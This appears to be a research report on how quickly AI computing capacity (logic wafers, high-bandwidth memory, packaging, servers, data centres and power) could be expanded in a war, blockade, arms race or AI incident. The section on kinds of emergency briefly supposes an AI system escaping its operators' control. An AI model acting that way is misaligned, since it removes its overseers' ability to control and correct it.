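# How fast AI computing could be expanded in a security emergency, and how governments might respond

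## What has to be made, and what counts as a security emergency?

Compute is the computing capacity that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. It consists of AI chips (processors built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and the servers, data centres and electricity they need. Normally the market determines how much compute companies build and who uses it. A security emergency is a war, blockade, arms race or serious AI incident that leads a government to put security ahead of market allocation. The government may then want far more compute than it has, or it may have lost suppliers it depends on. How fast it can act depends on the lead time (the time from order to delivery) of everything between a bare silicon disc and a working data centre.

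Any emergency ramp-up, meaning a rapid rise in output or installed capacity, would start from an industry that is already building very fast. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), four American companies plan $720–740 billion of capital spending in 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Most of this probably buys AI equipment. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put AI infrastructure at more than half of planned spending for a similar group of firms. Microsoft had the money but cut its October figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

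Which operating site is largest depends on the measure. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks AI hardware through satellite images and permits. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is ahead by computing capacity, with the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2023, against 818,000 at New Carlisle, according to Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, which uses Epoch AI's data. These are outside estimates. Epoch AI expects its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time, so the ten per cent gap in power between the two sites is too small to show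 which has more.

### From wafer to working data centre

American companies, mainly Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, design most advanced AI chips but do not make the silicon themselves. Chips are made in a fab, a factory that uses lithography machines to print circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin silicon disc that holds many chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest layers. TSMC, based in Taiwan, makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to a figure CNAS cites. The finished wafer is cut into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating.

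A logic die needs data faster than ordinary memory can supply it. To produce each piece of text, a chip has to read through the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory dies right beside the logic die. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

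Advanced packaging then joins the logic die and the HBM stacks. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, they sit side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them, according to Epoch AI. TSMC also controls essentially all CoWoS capacity, so two of the three main steps in making an AI chip depend on one company, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan. Production takes weeks even when every machine is free. Epoch AI assumes in its production estimates that a chip's logic dies are made about 12 weeks before it is sold, and its memory and packaging about 8 weeks before.

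A finished chip can't be used on its own. Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, mount AI chips on boards with ordinary processors, storage and power supplies, and fit the boards into racks at plants in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States. Switches and optical links connect the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one model. Nvidia and Broadcom supply much of the switching silicon. Chinese firms make a large share of the optical modules, which is a weakness for an American emergency programme.

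The chips also need a building and a cooling system. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and dense AI racks increasingly need liquid cooling to remove it. Vertiv in the United States and Schneider Electric in France are among the large suppliers of the equipment. Cooling and electrical losses also increase the power a site needs. Epoch AI by default estimates peak demand at a site run by a company such as Amazon by multiplying the power of the computing hardware by 1.2, which would put New Carlisle at about 1,240 megawatts.

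That electricity comes through a grid connection or from generators on the site. A grid connection requires a utility's approval, a substation and large transformers, and often new lines and power stations further away. On-site generation, which is mostly gas, avoids part of the wait. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counted 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity that data centres would own or reserve for themselves. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that all the world's AI computing draws only tens of gigawatts, so much of that planned capacity may never be built. Generators also have order queues. Prominent manufacturers include GE Vernova and Caterpillar in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan.

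The supply chain is most concentrated at the start, where four companies in three countries control most of the advanced logic, memory and packaging. Thousands of firms can do the later work, such as pouring concrete and laying cable, and a government can hire them at home.

### The scarcest input sets the output

A chip with no memory is worth nothing, and no quantity of spare logic dies makes up for the missing stacks. Output therefore follows whichever input runs out first. With invented round numbers, suppose that each AI chip takes two logic dies, eight stacks of HBM and one packaging slot. In a given month the fabs deliver 200,000 logic dies, the memory makers deliver 640,000 stacks, and the packaging lines have 60,000 slots. Then

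output = the smallest of (200,000 ÷ 2), (640,000 ÷ 8) and (60,000 ÷ 1) = the smallest of 100,000, 80,000 and 60,000 = 60,000 chips.

Doubling the supply of logic dies only adds to the stock of unused dies. Raising packaging capacity by 50 per cent, to 90,000 slots, increases output by only 33 per cent, to 80,000 chips, because memory then runs out. Later steps can also limit how many chips are put to use. If only enough powered floor space for 50,000 chips opens that month, the other 30,000 go into storage.

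The industry has already gone through this sequence. CNAS names packaging as a binding limit on chip production in 2023, electricity for data centres as the most common limit on expansion in 2024 and 2025, and chip manufacturing itself in 2026. Measurements for 2025 also fit the rule. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply by value, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production. They could still get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but had few other buyers left to outbid for packaging and memory. By spring 2026 they had less scope to gain wafers this way, because the newest AI chips are concentrated on one generation of TSMC's process, 3 nanometre, and other customers hold contracts for much of the remaining capacity.

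The claim that chips are now the tightest limit is open to question, since much of CNAS's evidence comes from executives, who have reasons to overstate demand. The price evidence is harder to dismiss, because renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, when the chip was new. The limit also differs between firms. In late 2025 Microsoft still named energy as its main concern, and a few months later OpenAI's executives named chips.

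The rule is somewhat flexible. Using six stacks of memory per chip instead of eight would raise the memory limit in the example from 80,000 chips to about 107,000, though each chip would be weaker. Expectations also matter, because a company that foresees a power shortage orders fewer chips. Chipmakers then have less reason to expand, which makes a later chip shortage more likely.

### Days, months and years

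Compute can grow in three ways, and they differ mainly in how long they take.

The fastest option is to redirect what already exists, which takes days to months. Installed machines can change users without anyone making a chip. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s, as owned by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and used by Anthropic. Factory output takes longer to redirect. CNAS recounts that in March 2026, when uncertainty over the rules stalled sales of Nvidia's older H200 chip to China, Nvidia moved its share of TSMC's capacity to its next generation, Vera Rubin. On Epoch AI's assumptions, a wafer reassigned at the start of production becomes a saleable chip about three months later. Buyers can also take over existing orders for equipment. *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes how Anthropic took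 over a Texas firm's orders for 1.7 gigawatts of Caterpillar generators. Redirecting doesn't increase the total supply, however, so other users get less.

Running existing plants harder takes months and adds to total output if the plants have slack. TSMC's 3 nanometre lines ran at around 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025 and have run near or above 100 per cent since late that year, partly because the company has put off maintenance. Going from 70 to 100 per cent raises output by about 43 per cent, so those lines had a large reserve for an emergency in early 2025. Ordinary commercial demand has since used it up. Further increases take more work. TSMC is converting equipment from its older 5 nanometre process to support 3 nanometre production, according to 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, a Taiwanese account of the company's October 2026 earnings call. Each conversion takes capacity away from customers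 of the older process.

A new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, according to CNAS, largely because clean rooms are so hard to build. TSMC hopes to be faster with another 3 nanometre fab at Tainan in southern Taiwan. It announced the fab in October 2026 and plans to start volume production in the first half of 2028, according to 张's *台积电法说会*. That is the company's own schedule, and a fab in a new country would be unlikely to match it, because TSMC already has plants and suppliers in Tainan. Data centres are faster to build, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest now go from empty land to operation in under two years. A government starting from nothing could therefore well finish a data centre before it had the chips to put in it.

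### Four kinds of emergency

Different kinds of emergency strain different parts of the supply chain. One kind is a state-backed race, in which governments pay for or direct efforts to build the most advanced AI before a rival does. Demand rises for the newest chips, gathered in a few very large sites for training. Supply is intact at first but can't grow fast enough to keep up. TSMC has reportedly already turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for extra capacity, so for a year or two public money would mostly raise prices and move chips from one buyer to another. A race may last long enough for new fabs to matter, which is less likely in the other cases. It also gives each side a motive to reduce the other's supply through export controls, which require a licence to send specified goods or technology abroad. American rules classify chips partly by total processing performance (TPP),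 which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second therefore has a TPP of 8,000.

In a wartime surge in military demand, by contrast, armed forces would want to run models more than train them, for intelligence analysis, planning, cyber operations and drones. They would want some of that capacity in secure or remote places. The amount could be modest compared with what the cloud companies already operate, though nobody outside government can say with much confidence. Supplies other than AI chips would also come under pressure, since weapons production competes for electronics, generators, transformers and electricians. The first remedy is to give defence orders priority. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president do this, as well as allocate materials and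 finance production.

A war or blockade would cut supply rather than raise demand. If Taiwan's plants stopped, advanced logic dies would become the scarcest input. Korean and American memory would have almost no dies to be packaged with, and output of leading AI chips would fall close to zero once the chips already past the fabs had been finished. Governments could not make up the loss by running Taiwan's plants harder, because the plants would be out of reach. Existing data centres elsewhere would keep running, but the stock of compute would stop growing and then slowly wear out. A country's position would depend on what it had installed or stored when shipments stopped.

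The last kind is a theft of model weights or another serious AI incident, such as a system that escapes its operators' control. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model without paying for its training, but still needs compute to run it, so a theft makes a rival's existing chips more valuable. A government might respond by rushing to build a better model, which would raise the victim's demand for compute, or by halting training, which would leave machines idle. This is the only kind of emergency in which demand for compute could plausibly fall. No chip factories would close, but usable supply may still shrink if the authorities allow sensitive models only in data centres that meet a demanding standard, such as the upper end of the five security levels that the research organisation RAND has defined for protecting weights.

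Real crises would combine more than one kind of emergency. A war over Taiwan would raise military demand for compute in the same weeks that the supply of wafers stopped. The only quick source of compute would then be machines that commercial customers were already using.

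## How quickly could more AI chips be made?

An emergency order for more AI chips would produce very few extra ones in its first five or six months. Most of the chips due to reach data centres in that time would already be ordered and partly made. Later, a government could shift production capacity from phones and PCs to AI chips, and use plants that companies had begun building before the emergency. A new fab ordered on the first day would probably produce nothing for at least two years.

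According to CNAS, production of AI compute has been more than tripling each year. At that rate, a programme that raised output by 20 per cent would put the industry only about two months ahead of its current trend.

### How much capacity AI chips already use

How much AI chip production could grow in the first year depends mostly on how much capacity other products use, because a government could redirect that capacity. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of CoWoS packaging and HBM but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic, meaning dies from TSMC's 3 and 5 nanometre generations and their equivalents elsewhere.

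No company publishes these shares, so Epoch AI estimated them from both supply and demand. For the supply of logic, it divided TSMC's reported revenue from each generation of wafers by an estimated price, about $20,000 for a 3 nanometre wafer, then scaled up the result on the assumption that TSMC has around 90 per cent of the world's advanced capacity. For packaging, it drew a straight line between analysts' figures for CoWoS capacity at each year-end. For memory, it started from Micron's estimate of a $35 billion HBM market in 2025. After adjusting for the weeks between making a part and selling the chip, Epoch AI arrived at a supply of 3.2–3.5 million logic wafers, 580,000–625,000 packaging wafers and $31.6 billion of HBM.

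To estimate demand, Epoch AI inferred chip sales from financial filings and analysts' reports, then added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. It multiplied these numbers by the amount of silicon, memory and packaging in each type of chip, with an allowance for faulty parts. It ran the calculation many times, drawing the uncertain values at random from plausible ranges, and reported the median.

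The chip counts are the least reliable of these figures, because they rest on an assumed mix of products and assumed prices, and an error in either affects all three shares. The wafer counts look more reliable. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts its 3 nanometre figures for 2025 between 4 and 13 per cent above those of SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. In May 2026, after TSMC had added CoWoS capacity, Epoch AI estimated the four designers' share of CoWoS at roughly 80–85 per cent and their share of logic at about 11 per cent. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but no likely error would close the gap between logic and the other two inputs.

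### Logic wafers

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC finished about 400,000 wafers on its 3 nanometre process and about 576,000 on its 5 nanometre family in the last quarter of 2025. Output at 3 nanometres has grown since. TSMC's quarterly figures imply that its revenue from 3 nanometre wafers rose by roughly 60 per cent between that quarter and the third quarter of 2026, though higher prices may account for part of this.

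AI's small share of advanced logic in 2025 is a poor guide to 2026, because the main AI chips are all moving to the 3 nanometre process at once. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article from March 2026 (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), forecasts that AI will take just under 60 per cent of 3 nanometre output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. These figures cover a single process and include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers, which Epoch AI leaves out, so the jump from 12 to 60 per cent is partly due to the difference in definition.

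The forecast for 2027 also depends on phone makers moving to the newer 2 nanometre process, as many plan to. TSMC's latest results fit the general picture. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, which includes AI chips but also PC processors, brought in 68 per cent of revenue and smartphones 21 per cent, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026).

A wafer that TSMC started on the first day of an emergency would yield saleable chips after five or six months. A leading-edge wafer commonly spends around three months in the fab. Epoch AI assumes that about ten more weeks, and possibly as many as 14, pass between the finished logic wafer and the sale of its chips. Testing the wafer and cutting it up takes one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and further tests take about another eight.

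Building the clean room takes up much of the two to four years needed for a new fab. One speck of dust can ruin a chip, so engineers must finish a very large, very clean space before bringing in any machines. Chiam and colleagues say a lack of clean-room space keeps TSMC from simply starting more 3 nanometre wafers, and in March 2026 they expected the shortage to last another two years.

Even after a fab's building is finished, production is most of a year away. By October 2026 TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab and was installing the machines, but 张 reports that the company expects volume production there only in the third quarter of 2027. That fab would also be some insurance against a blockade of Taiwan. TSMC's other 3 nanometre fabs will follow a similar timetable, with one in Tainan due in the first half of 2027, another there a year later and one in Japan in 2028.

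None of this capacity is spare. CNAS cites a report that customers had booked all of the capacity at TSMC's planned fourth Arizona fab before construction began. A government that wanted another fab would also have to wait for equipment. In July TSMC's finance chief foresaw no bottlenecks in the company's expansion. By October he described the equipment supply as tight, but said TSMC had planned for this with its suppliers.

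Developing a better manufacturing process would take even longer. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that developing a new process, building the capacity and raising output now takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". An emergency programme would therefore do better to copy a process that already works. After 3 nanometres, the obvious candidate is 2 nanometres, which entered volume production in late 2025. TSMC expects its annual 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027, though CNAS cites a report that customers have booked it through 2028.

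### High-bandwidth memory

Analysts usually measure HBM in dollars because stacks differ in size and speed. Epoch AI estimates that the world market grew from $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $11.2 billion in the fourth. The four American designers bought nearly all the HBM sold in the second half of 2025. By May 2026 all three makers had effectively sold out their supply, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to continue through 2027.

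HBM is made from DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, but it takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. This is partly because thousands of vertical wires run through each die to connect it to its neighbours in the stack, taking up area that could have held memory cells. The wide connection to the logic die takes up more area.

Stacking also multiplies the effect of faults. If each die had a 98 per cent chance of surviving the process (an invented figure) and one bad die ruined the stack, a stack of eight would work 85 per cent of the time (0.98 to the power of 8) and a stack of twelve 78 per cent. Several AI chips are now moving from stacks of eight to stacks of twelve. Nvidia also wants the newest generation, HBM4, to run at speeds that memory makers struggle to reach without discarding many parts. Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio of wafers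 to rise from about three to nearly four with HBM4, and to rise further in 2027.

Epoch AI allows eight weeks between committing memory to a chip and selling the chip, but this can take 16. The memory maker has to start months before the memory is committed, because it must process the DRAM wafers, then thin, stack and test the dies. New memory fabs take years to build for the same reason as logic fabs.

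Converting DRAM lines to HBM would be quicker than building new ones, but memory makers currently have little reason to do it. CNAS says that some DRAM prices rose more than 600 per cent in 2025, and by March 2026 high prices had pushed margins on ordinary memory close to, or above, those on HBM. Buyers would have to offer more than the contracted price to get extra HBM stacks.

Memory is also hard to move from one customer to another. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026) explains that HBM must be certified for a specific AI chip, which includes checks on timing and on how it works with the logic die. HBM built for one company's chip may therefore not work in another's, even if a government orders the transfer. Nvidia certified three suppliers of HBM4 in June 2026, but early estimates put SK Hynix's share of the orders for Nvidia's Rubin chips at 60–70 per cent.

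Memory chip makers expect a long shortage. Micron's chief executive said in December 2025 that supply would remain well below demand for the foreseeable future, and SK Hynix's chief executive has said that the shortage could last until 2030. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines, which is stronger evidence than the sellers' statements because sellers benefit when buyers expect a shortage.

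### Advanced packaging

Packaging has expanded much faster than logic. Epoch AI puts CoWoS capacity at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later, and expects 90,000–110,000 by the end of 2026. TechSoda, citing the market researcher TrendForce, gives 120,000–140,000 for the same date. By either estimate, TSMC can add a lot of packaging capacity in about a year, at least where it has buildings ready. Packaging lines don't need the scarcest lithography machines, because the wiring on an interposer is far coarser than the circuits on a logic die.

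People in the industry disagree about whether packaging still limits output. Chiam and colleagues called it "tight but easing" in March 2026, and TrendForce expected the shortfall to narrow from about 20 per cent early in the year to 10 per cent by the end. But analysts reportedly cut their forecast for Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million for lack of CoWoS. In October Wei said packaging still fell short of demand, although TSMC was adding a great deal of capacity every year, according to NOWnews's *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026).

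These accounts are compatible if TSMC expands packaging only as fast as it expects to have wafers to package, as Chiam and colleagues say it does. Packaging lines would then always look nearly full, and a sudden increase in the supply of logic dies would exceed packaging capacity within weeks.

### What redirecting output could yield

If AI chips use a share *s* of some input, a government that diverted all the rest from other products could raise AI chip output by at most a factor of 1 ÷ *s*. The table applies this limit to Epoch AI's shares for 2025 and to the forecasts by Chiam and colleagues for the 3 nanometre process.

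| Input | AI's share | Maximum multiple of AI's supply |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic, 2025 | 12% | 8.3 |
| CoWoS packaging, 2025 | 90% | 1.1 |
| HBM, 2025 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 3 nanometre wafers, 2026 (forecast) | just under 60% | 1.7 |
| 3 nanometre wafers, 2027 (forecast) | 86% | 1.2 |

Since a chip needs all three inputs, output can grow only as much as the input that can be increased least. In 2025 a government could have increased the supply of logic for AI about eightfold and still ended up with only about 11 per cent more finished chips. The larger change since then is in logic, where the 3 nanometre lines will have little room left for such an increase by 2027.

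The gain from redirecting logic production would be smaller than the table suggests. Redirecting all of it would leave nothing for phones, PCs or military equipment that relies on the same lines. A fab can't use a 5 nanometre wafer for a chip designed for 3 nanometres, or turn a half-finished phone processor into an AI chip. Some of the output that Epoch AI counts as other uses also goes into AI data centres as processors and network switches, so redirecting it would leave new AI chips without parts they need.

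For memory, though, the limit is too strict, because it treats HBM as a fixed pool when makers can convert ordinary DRAM lines. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25 per cent fall in shipments of consumer devices would free DRAM equal to nearly 80 per cent of HBM demand in 2026, measured in bits. The same wafers would hold only a third or a quarter as many bits of HBM:

80% ÷ 3 ≈ 27%, or 80% ÷ 4 = 20%.

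A 25 per cent cut in consumer electronics might raise HBM supply by 20–25 per cent, if memory makers had enough stacking equipment and could get the product certified. They probably count on part of this increase already, since Chiam and colleagues think the makers' plans allow for a 10–15 per cent fall in consumer shipments.

The same cut would help less with logic. Chiam and colleagues estimate that smartphones will use 437,000 wafers made on the 3 nanometre process in 2026. Moving a quarter of these, about 109,000 wafers, to AI would allow TSMC to make the dies for about 700,000 more Rubin chips, or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7. But AI already uses roughly 60 per cent of the process's output. Since smartphones use at most the other 40 per cent, AI must be taking at least 650,000 wafers, and the extra wafers would add at most about 17 per cent. Taking logic and memory together, cutting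 consumer production by a quarter might yield perhaps 10 to 17 per cent more AI chips, after a delay of about six months and only if packaging kept up.

These limits apply to total output. A government could still get many more chips for its own programme by taking over AI companies' orders.

### Why chipmakers didn't build more plants earlier

The 2026 shortage goes back to investment decisions in 2023 and 2024. CNAS found that TSMC and the main memory makers spent less on new plant in each of those years than in 2022, even though orders for AI chips were soaring after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025.

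The companies had recently been misled by a false boom. Early in the pandemic, carmakers and electronics firms cancelled their chip orders. When demand came back, they found that other customers had taken their places in the queue. The shortage cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021. Worried customers began ordering the same chips twice to secure a supply, and chipmakers built plants to meet the inflated orders. When the duplicate orders disappeared, the chipmakers had too much capacity and large losses.

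Memory makers have been through many cycles of shortage and oversupply. A shortage raises prices, which encourages them all to build, and the new plants open together two or three years later and bring prices down. More than 20 companies made memory on a significant scale in the 1990s. Bankruptcies and takeovers have left three, and they were losing money on memory in 2023. Better technology can't relieve a shortage as it once did, because the amount of memory that fits on a given area of silicon has grown little in the past decade.

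TSMC also struggles to tell real demand from padded orders. In November 2025 Wei said demand for advanced chips was about three times what the company could make, while Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* gives a rough estimate of 110–120 per cent of available capacity. The orders customers will actually pay for may well be closer to the lower figure. TSMC has reportedly kept capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, in case AI demand fades. It has also sent staff to the United States to check cloud companies' progress on data centres and power supplies.

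The company has since become much more willing to expand. It plans to spend $60–64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, and analysts expect it to spend between $75 billion and $90 billion in 2027. Counting packaging plants, it has nearly 20 factories under way, 13 of them in Taiwan.

Even so, the shortage may not end soon. In April 2026 Wei expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027. 郑 reports that by October Wei was saying the gap was still large, and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their requests as TSMC expanded. If fear of a glut is holding back investment, a government could encourage more by promising to buy the output or pay for idle plants. It would have to make that promise years before the emergency in which the extra capacity was needed.

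### Possible shortcuts

The quickest source of extra chips is the stock that designers have not yet sold. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held finished goods that had cost it $8.8 billion to make and partly finished goods of the same value, although these totals cover all its businesses. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, which it probably meant to sell to China. A government could claim such stock in days, but only once, and there may be little of it when chips are scarce.

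Priority processing would speed up chips that have already entered the fab. Fabs routinely let a few urgent batches, known as hot lots, go to the front of the queue at each machine. This can save weeks, which would matter for a new military chip or a replacement for a destroyed shipment. It doesn't increase total output, since every other batch waits longer, and the advantage disappears if too many batches get priority.

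Deferring maintenance raises output for a time, but TSMC is already doing it on the 3 nanometre lines. Deferring more would bring a growing risk of breakdowns and faulty wafers, so this would help least in a long emergency. TSMC is also moving some production steps to other fabs and sharing machines between its 7, 5 and 3 nanometre processes. These changes probably explain part of the growth in 3 nanometre revenue during 2026, and show that a factory running at full capacity can still raise its output somewhat over several quarters.

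Packaging is the easiest step to outsource. ASE and its subsidiary SPIL in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States have taken on CoWoS work, and Nvidia turned to Amkor to package H200s for China. Intel has its own method, EMIB, which Amazon and Google are adopting to different degrees. A chip designed for one method needs some redesign for another, so firms that already do CoWoS can add capacity fastest. But extra packaging lines would sit idle if logic and memory were also in short supply.

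Samsung and Intel are the only other companies outside China that make logic chips at anything near TSMC's level. Samsung has won orders for two generations of Tesla's AI chips and has entered the supply chain for Nvidia's data-centre products. The US government backs Intel. Their spare capacity would be of limited use in the first year of an emergency, because engineers have to redesign and test a chip for each company's process, which probably takes a year or more for a large AI chip. A government could shorten this delay by paying designers to prepare versions for a second manufacturer before an emergency. Tesla's AI chips are a commercial example of using two manufacturers, since Samsung and TSMC will both make them.

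Older designs may offer more room to increase production. Nvidia makes its Blackwell chips on a version of the 5 nanometre process, and Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than newer Rubin chips in 2026. TSMC still makes large numbers of 5 nanometre wafers for other customers, so a government could ask for more Blackwells without any new design. They would need HBM and CoWoS like any other large AI chip. TSMC is also converting some of its 5 nanometre machines to 3 nanometre work, so the capacity that could be used for extra Blackwells shrinks a little each quarter.

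Gaming graphics cards avoid both shortages because they use a different kind of memory and simpler packaging. Their memory is too small for the largest models, and the links between cards are too slow for big training runs. But they could run smaller models for analysts or drone operators, which may be most of what armed forces want in a wartime surge.

The most ambitious proposal is Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk is planning with Tesla and SpaceX. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that Musk aims for a first test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, though he says this timing is considerably uncertain. The timetable looks very optimistic, because TSMC needs two years or more to build another copy of a factory it already knows how to run, and a new company must also learn a manufacturing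 process and find experienced staff.

A partner could remove much of that difficulty, and TSMC has held early talks about using the site. Wei insists that TSMC must operate any fab it uses there. Musk wants Terafab to run its own fabs, and said before Wei's remarks that TSMC might sublease part of the site "but nothing more than that", according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Neither side had announced an agreement by late October. Even if Musk meets his dates, Terafab will not help in an emergency that begins before mid-2028.

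## How quickly could servers, data centres and electricity be added?

A government that took over existing orders could have hundreds of thousands of AI chips within months, but it would also need somewhere to run them. The quickest recent project filled an empty factory with 100,000 chips in about four months. New sites of around a gigawatt have taken from 15 months to about two and a half years. The wait for electricity varies most, from a few months to seven years.

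### Assembling servers and racks

Contract manufacturers assemble chips into working racks mostly in Taiwan and Mexico, but Foxconn and Wistron have also set up plants for Nvidia's systems in Houston and Fort Worth, Texas. Once the boards are in a rack, workers connect the power, cooling and data lines and test the whole rack under load. Nvidia's standard Blackwell rack holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, so it needs liquid cooling to remove most of the heat. One leaking joint or bad cable can disable a rack, and faults like these delayed early deliveries in late 2024 and early 2025.

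Racks can be installed quickly once they work. The first site in Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centres, is at Abilene, Texas. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the first racks arrived in June 2025 and the first building, with about 50,000 chips, was fully running by late September. At 72 chips per rack, that is about 700 racks in three months, or seven or eight a day. Server assemblers can also add shifts and production lines without needing the clean rooms that slow chipmakers' expansion.

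Shortages of parts are more likely to delay servers. CNAS found that demand from AI servers pushed up the price of flash storage by more than 300 per cent in 2025, and it expects ordinary processors to run short as AI models do more tasks such as browsing the web. Meta has extended the planned life of some older data centres because it can't buy new servers fast enough.

Switch chips come largely from TSMC's busy fabs, and only a handful of firms make the lasers for optical modules in volume. Power supplies, pumps and the metal plates that cool the chips have more suppliers, who can probably expand production within months. Outside the rack, large chillers and electrical switchgear often take a year or more to arrive, and big transformers take even longer.

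### How long recent sites took

The best-known fast build is Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, the first cluster that xAI (now SpaceXAI) built. In 2024, the company turned a closed Electrolux appliance factory into a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100s in 122 days, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Berg and Ho (2025) say that 16 months would normally be very impressive for a similar project, in their Epoch AI article *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*

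The first building at Abilene took 16 months from the start of land clearing, 12 months longer than Colossus 1. It has the computing capacity of 127,000 H100s, slightly more than Colossus 1 had at first. xAI skipped most of the construction at Colossus 1 by starting with a finished building. It also brought in mobile gas generators to avoid waiting for a grid connection, which utilities had said would take years, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. Colossus 1 had doubled in size less than six months after its first 100,000 chips were running.

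The next table gives times for three larger sites. The figures for the two outside Texas come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. They are outside estimates and cover only the power of the computing hardware.

| Site | Land clearing began | First hardware running | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | 239 MW after 8 months | 946 MW after 15 months |
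| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | 398 MW after 16 months | 910 MW after 25 months |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | 103 MW after 16 months | 824 MW after 29 months |

Colossus 2 took ten months less than New Carlisle to reach about the same size. Here too xAI started with an existing building, and it cleared the land beside it for more buildings. It put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval sooner there. A newer version of Epoch AI's database lists the site at 1,246 MW, which would put it ahead of New Carlisle in power as well as computing capacity.

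Amazon built New Carlisle as a row of similar buildings, with several under construction at once. It cools them with outside air, so it didn't have to wait for chillers. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe had thousands of people working around the clock. The site also had a 200 MW substation from 2022, which was enough for the first two buildings.

Building Abilene quickly led to problems. In its first winter the site went offline for days at a time because of trouble with power and cooling equipment, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The third and fourth buildings also missed their planned finishing date of March 2026. An emergency programme that cut testing short would probably have more equipment failures like these.

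Published construction times are hard to compare because companies start counting at different points. According to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024 and seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI counts from the first land clearing, seven months earlier, and estimates that the same buildings began operating around June 2025. Abilene's first phase took 12 months counting from when the walls started going up, or 16 months from when bulldozers began work.

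Forecasts also tend to be too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed five American sites likely to pass 1 gigawatt of total power, including cooling and losses, between January and July 2026. Going by Epoch AI's later figures, New Carlisle passed it about two months late, Colossus 2 up to four months late, and Abilene probably about four months late, in November 2026. Microsoft's site near Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, which Epoch AI had expected to reach a gigawatt in March and May, still seemed to be below it in November. Anyone planning for an emergency should probably add several months to companies' announced dates.

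### Where the electricity could come from

Building the shell of an American data centre typically takes 18–24 months. The average wait for power is four years, according to the property firm JLL, cited in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026). In Northern Virginia, the time to connect a data centre to the grid has grown from two years to as much as seven. Ohio's biggest utility had so many requests that it stopped taking them. Some developers get power much faster than average, though. New Carlisle, which Cleanview considers the first gigawatt-scale AI data centre in operation, runs on grid power.

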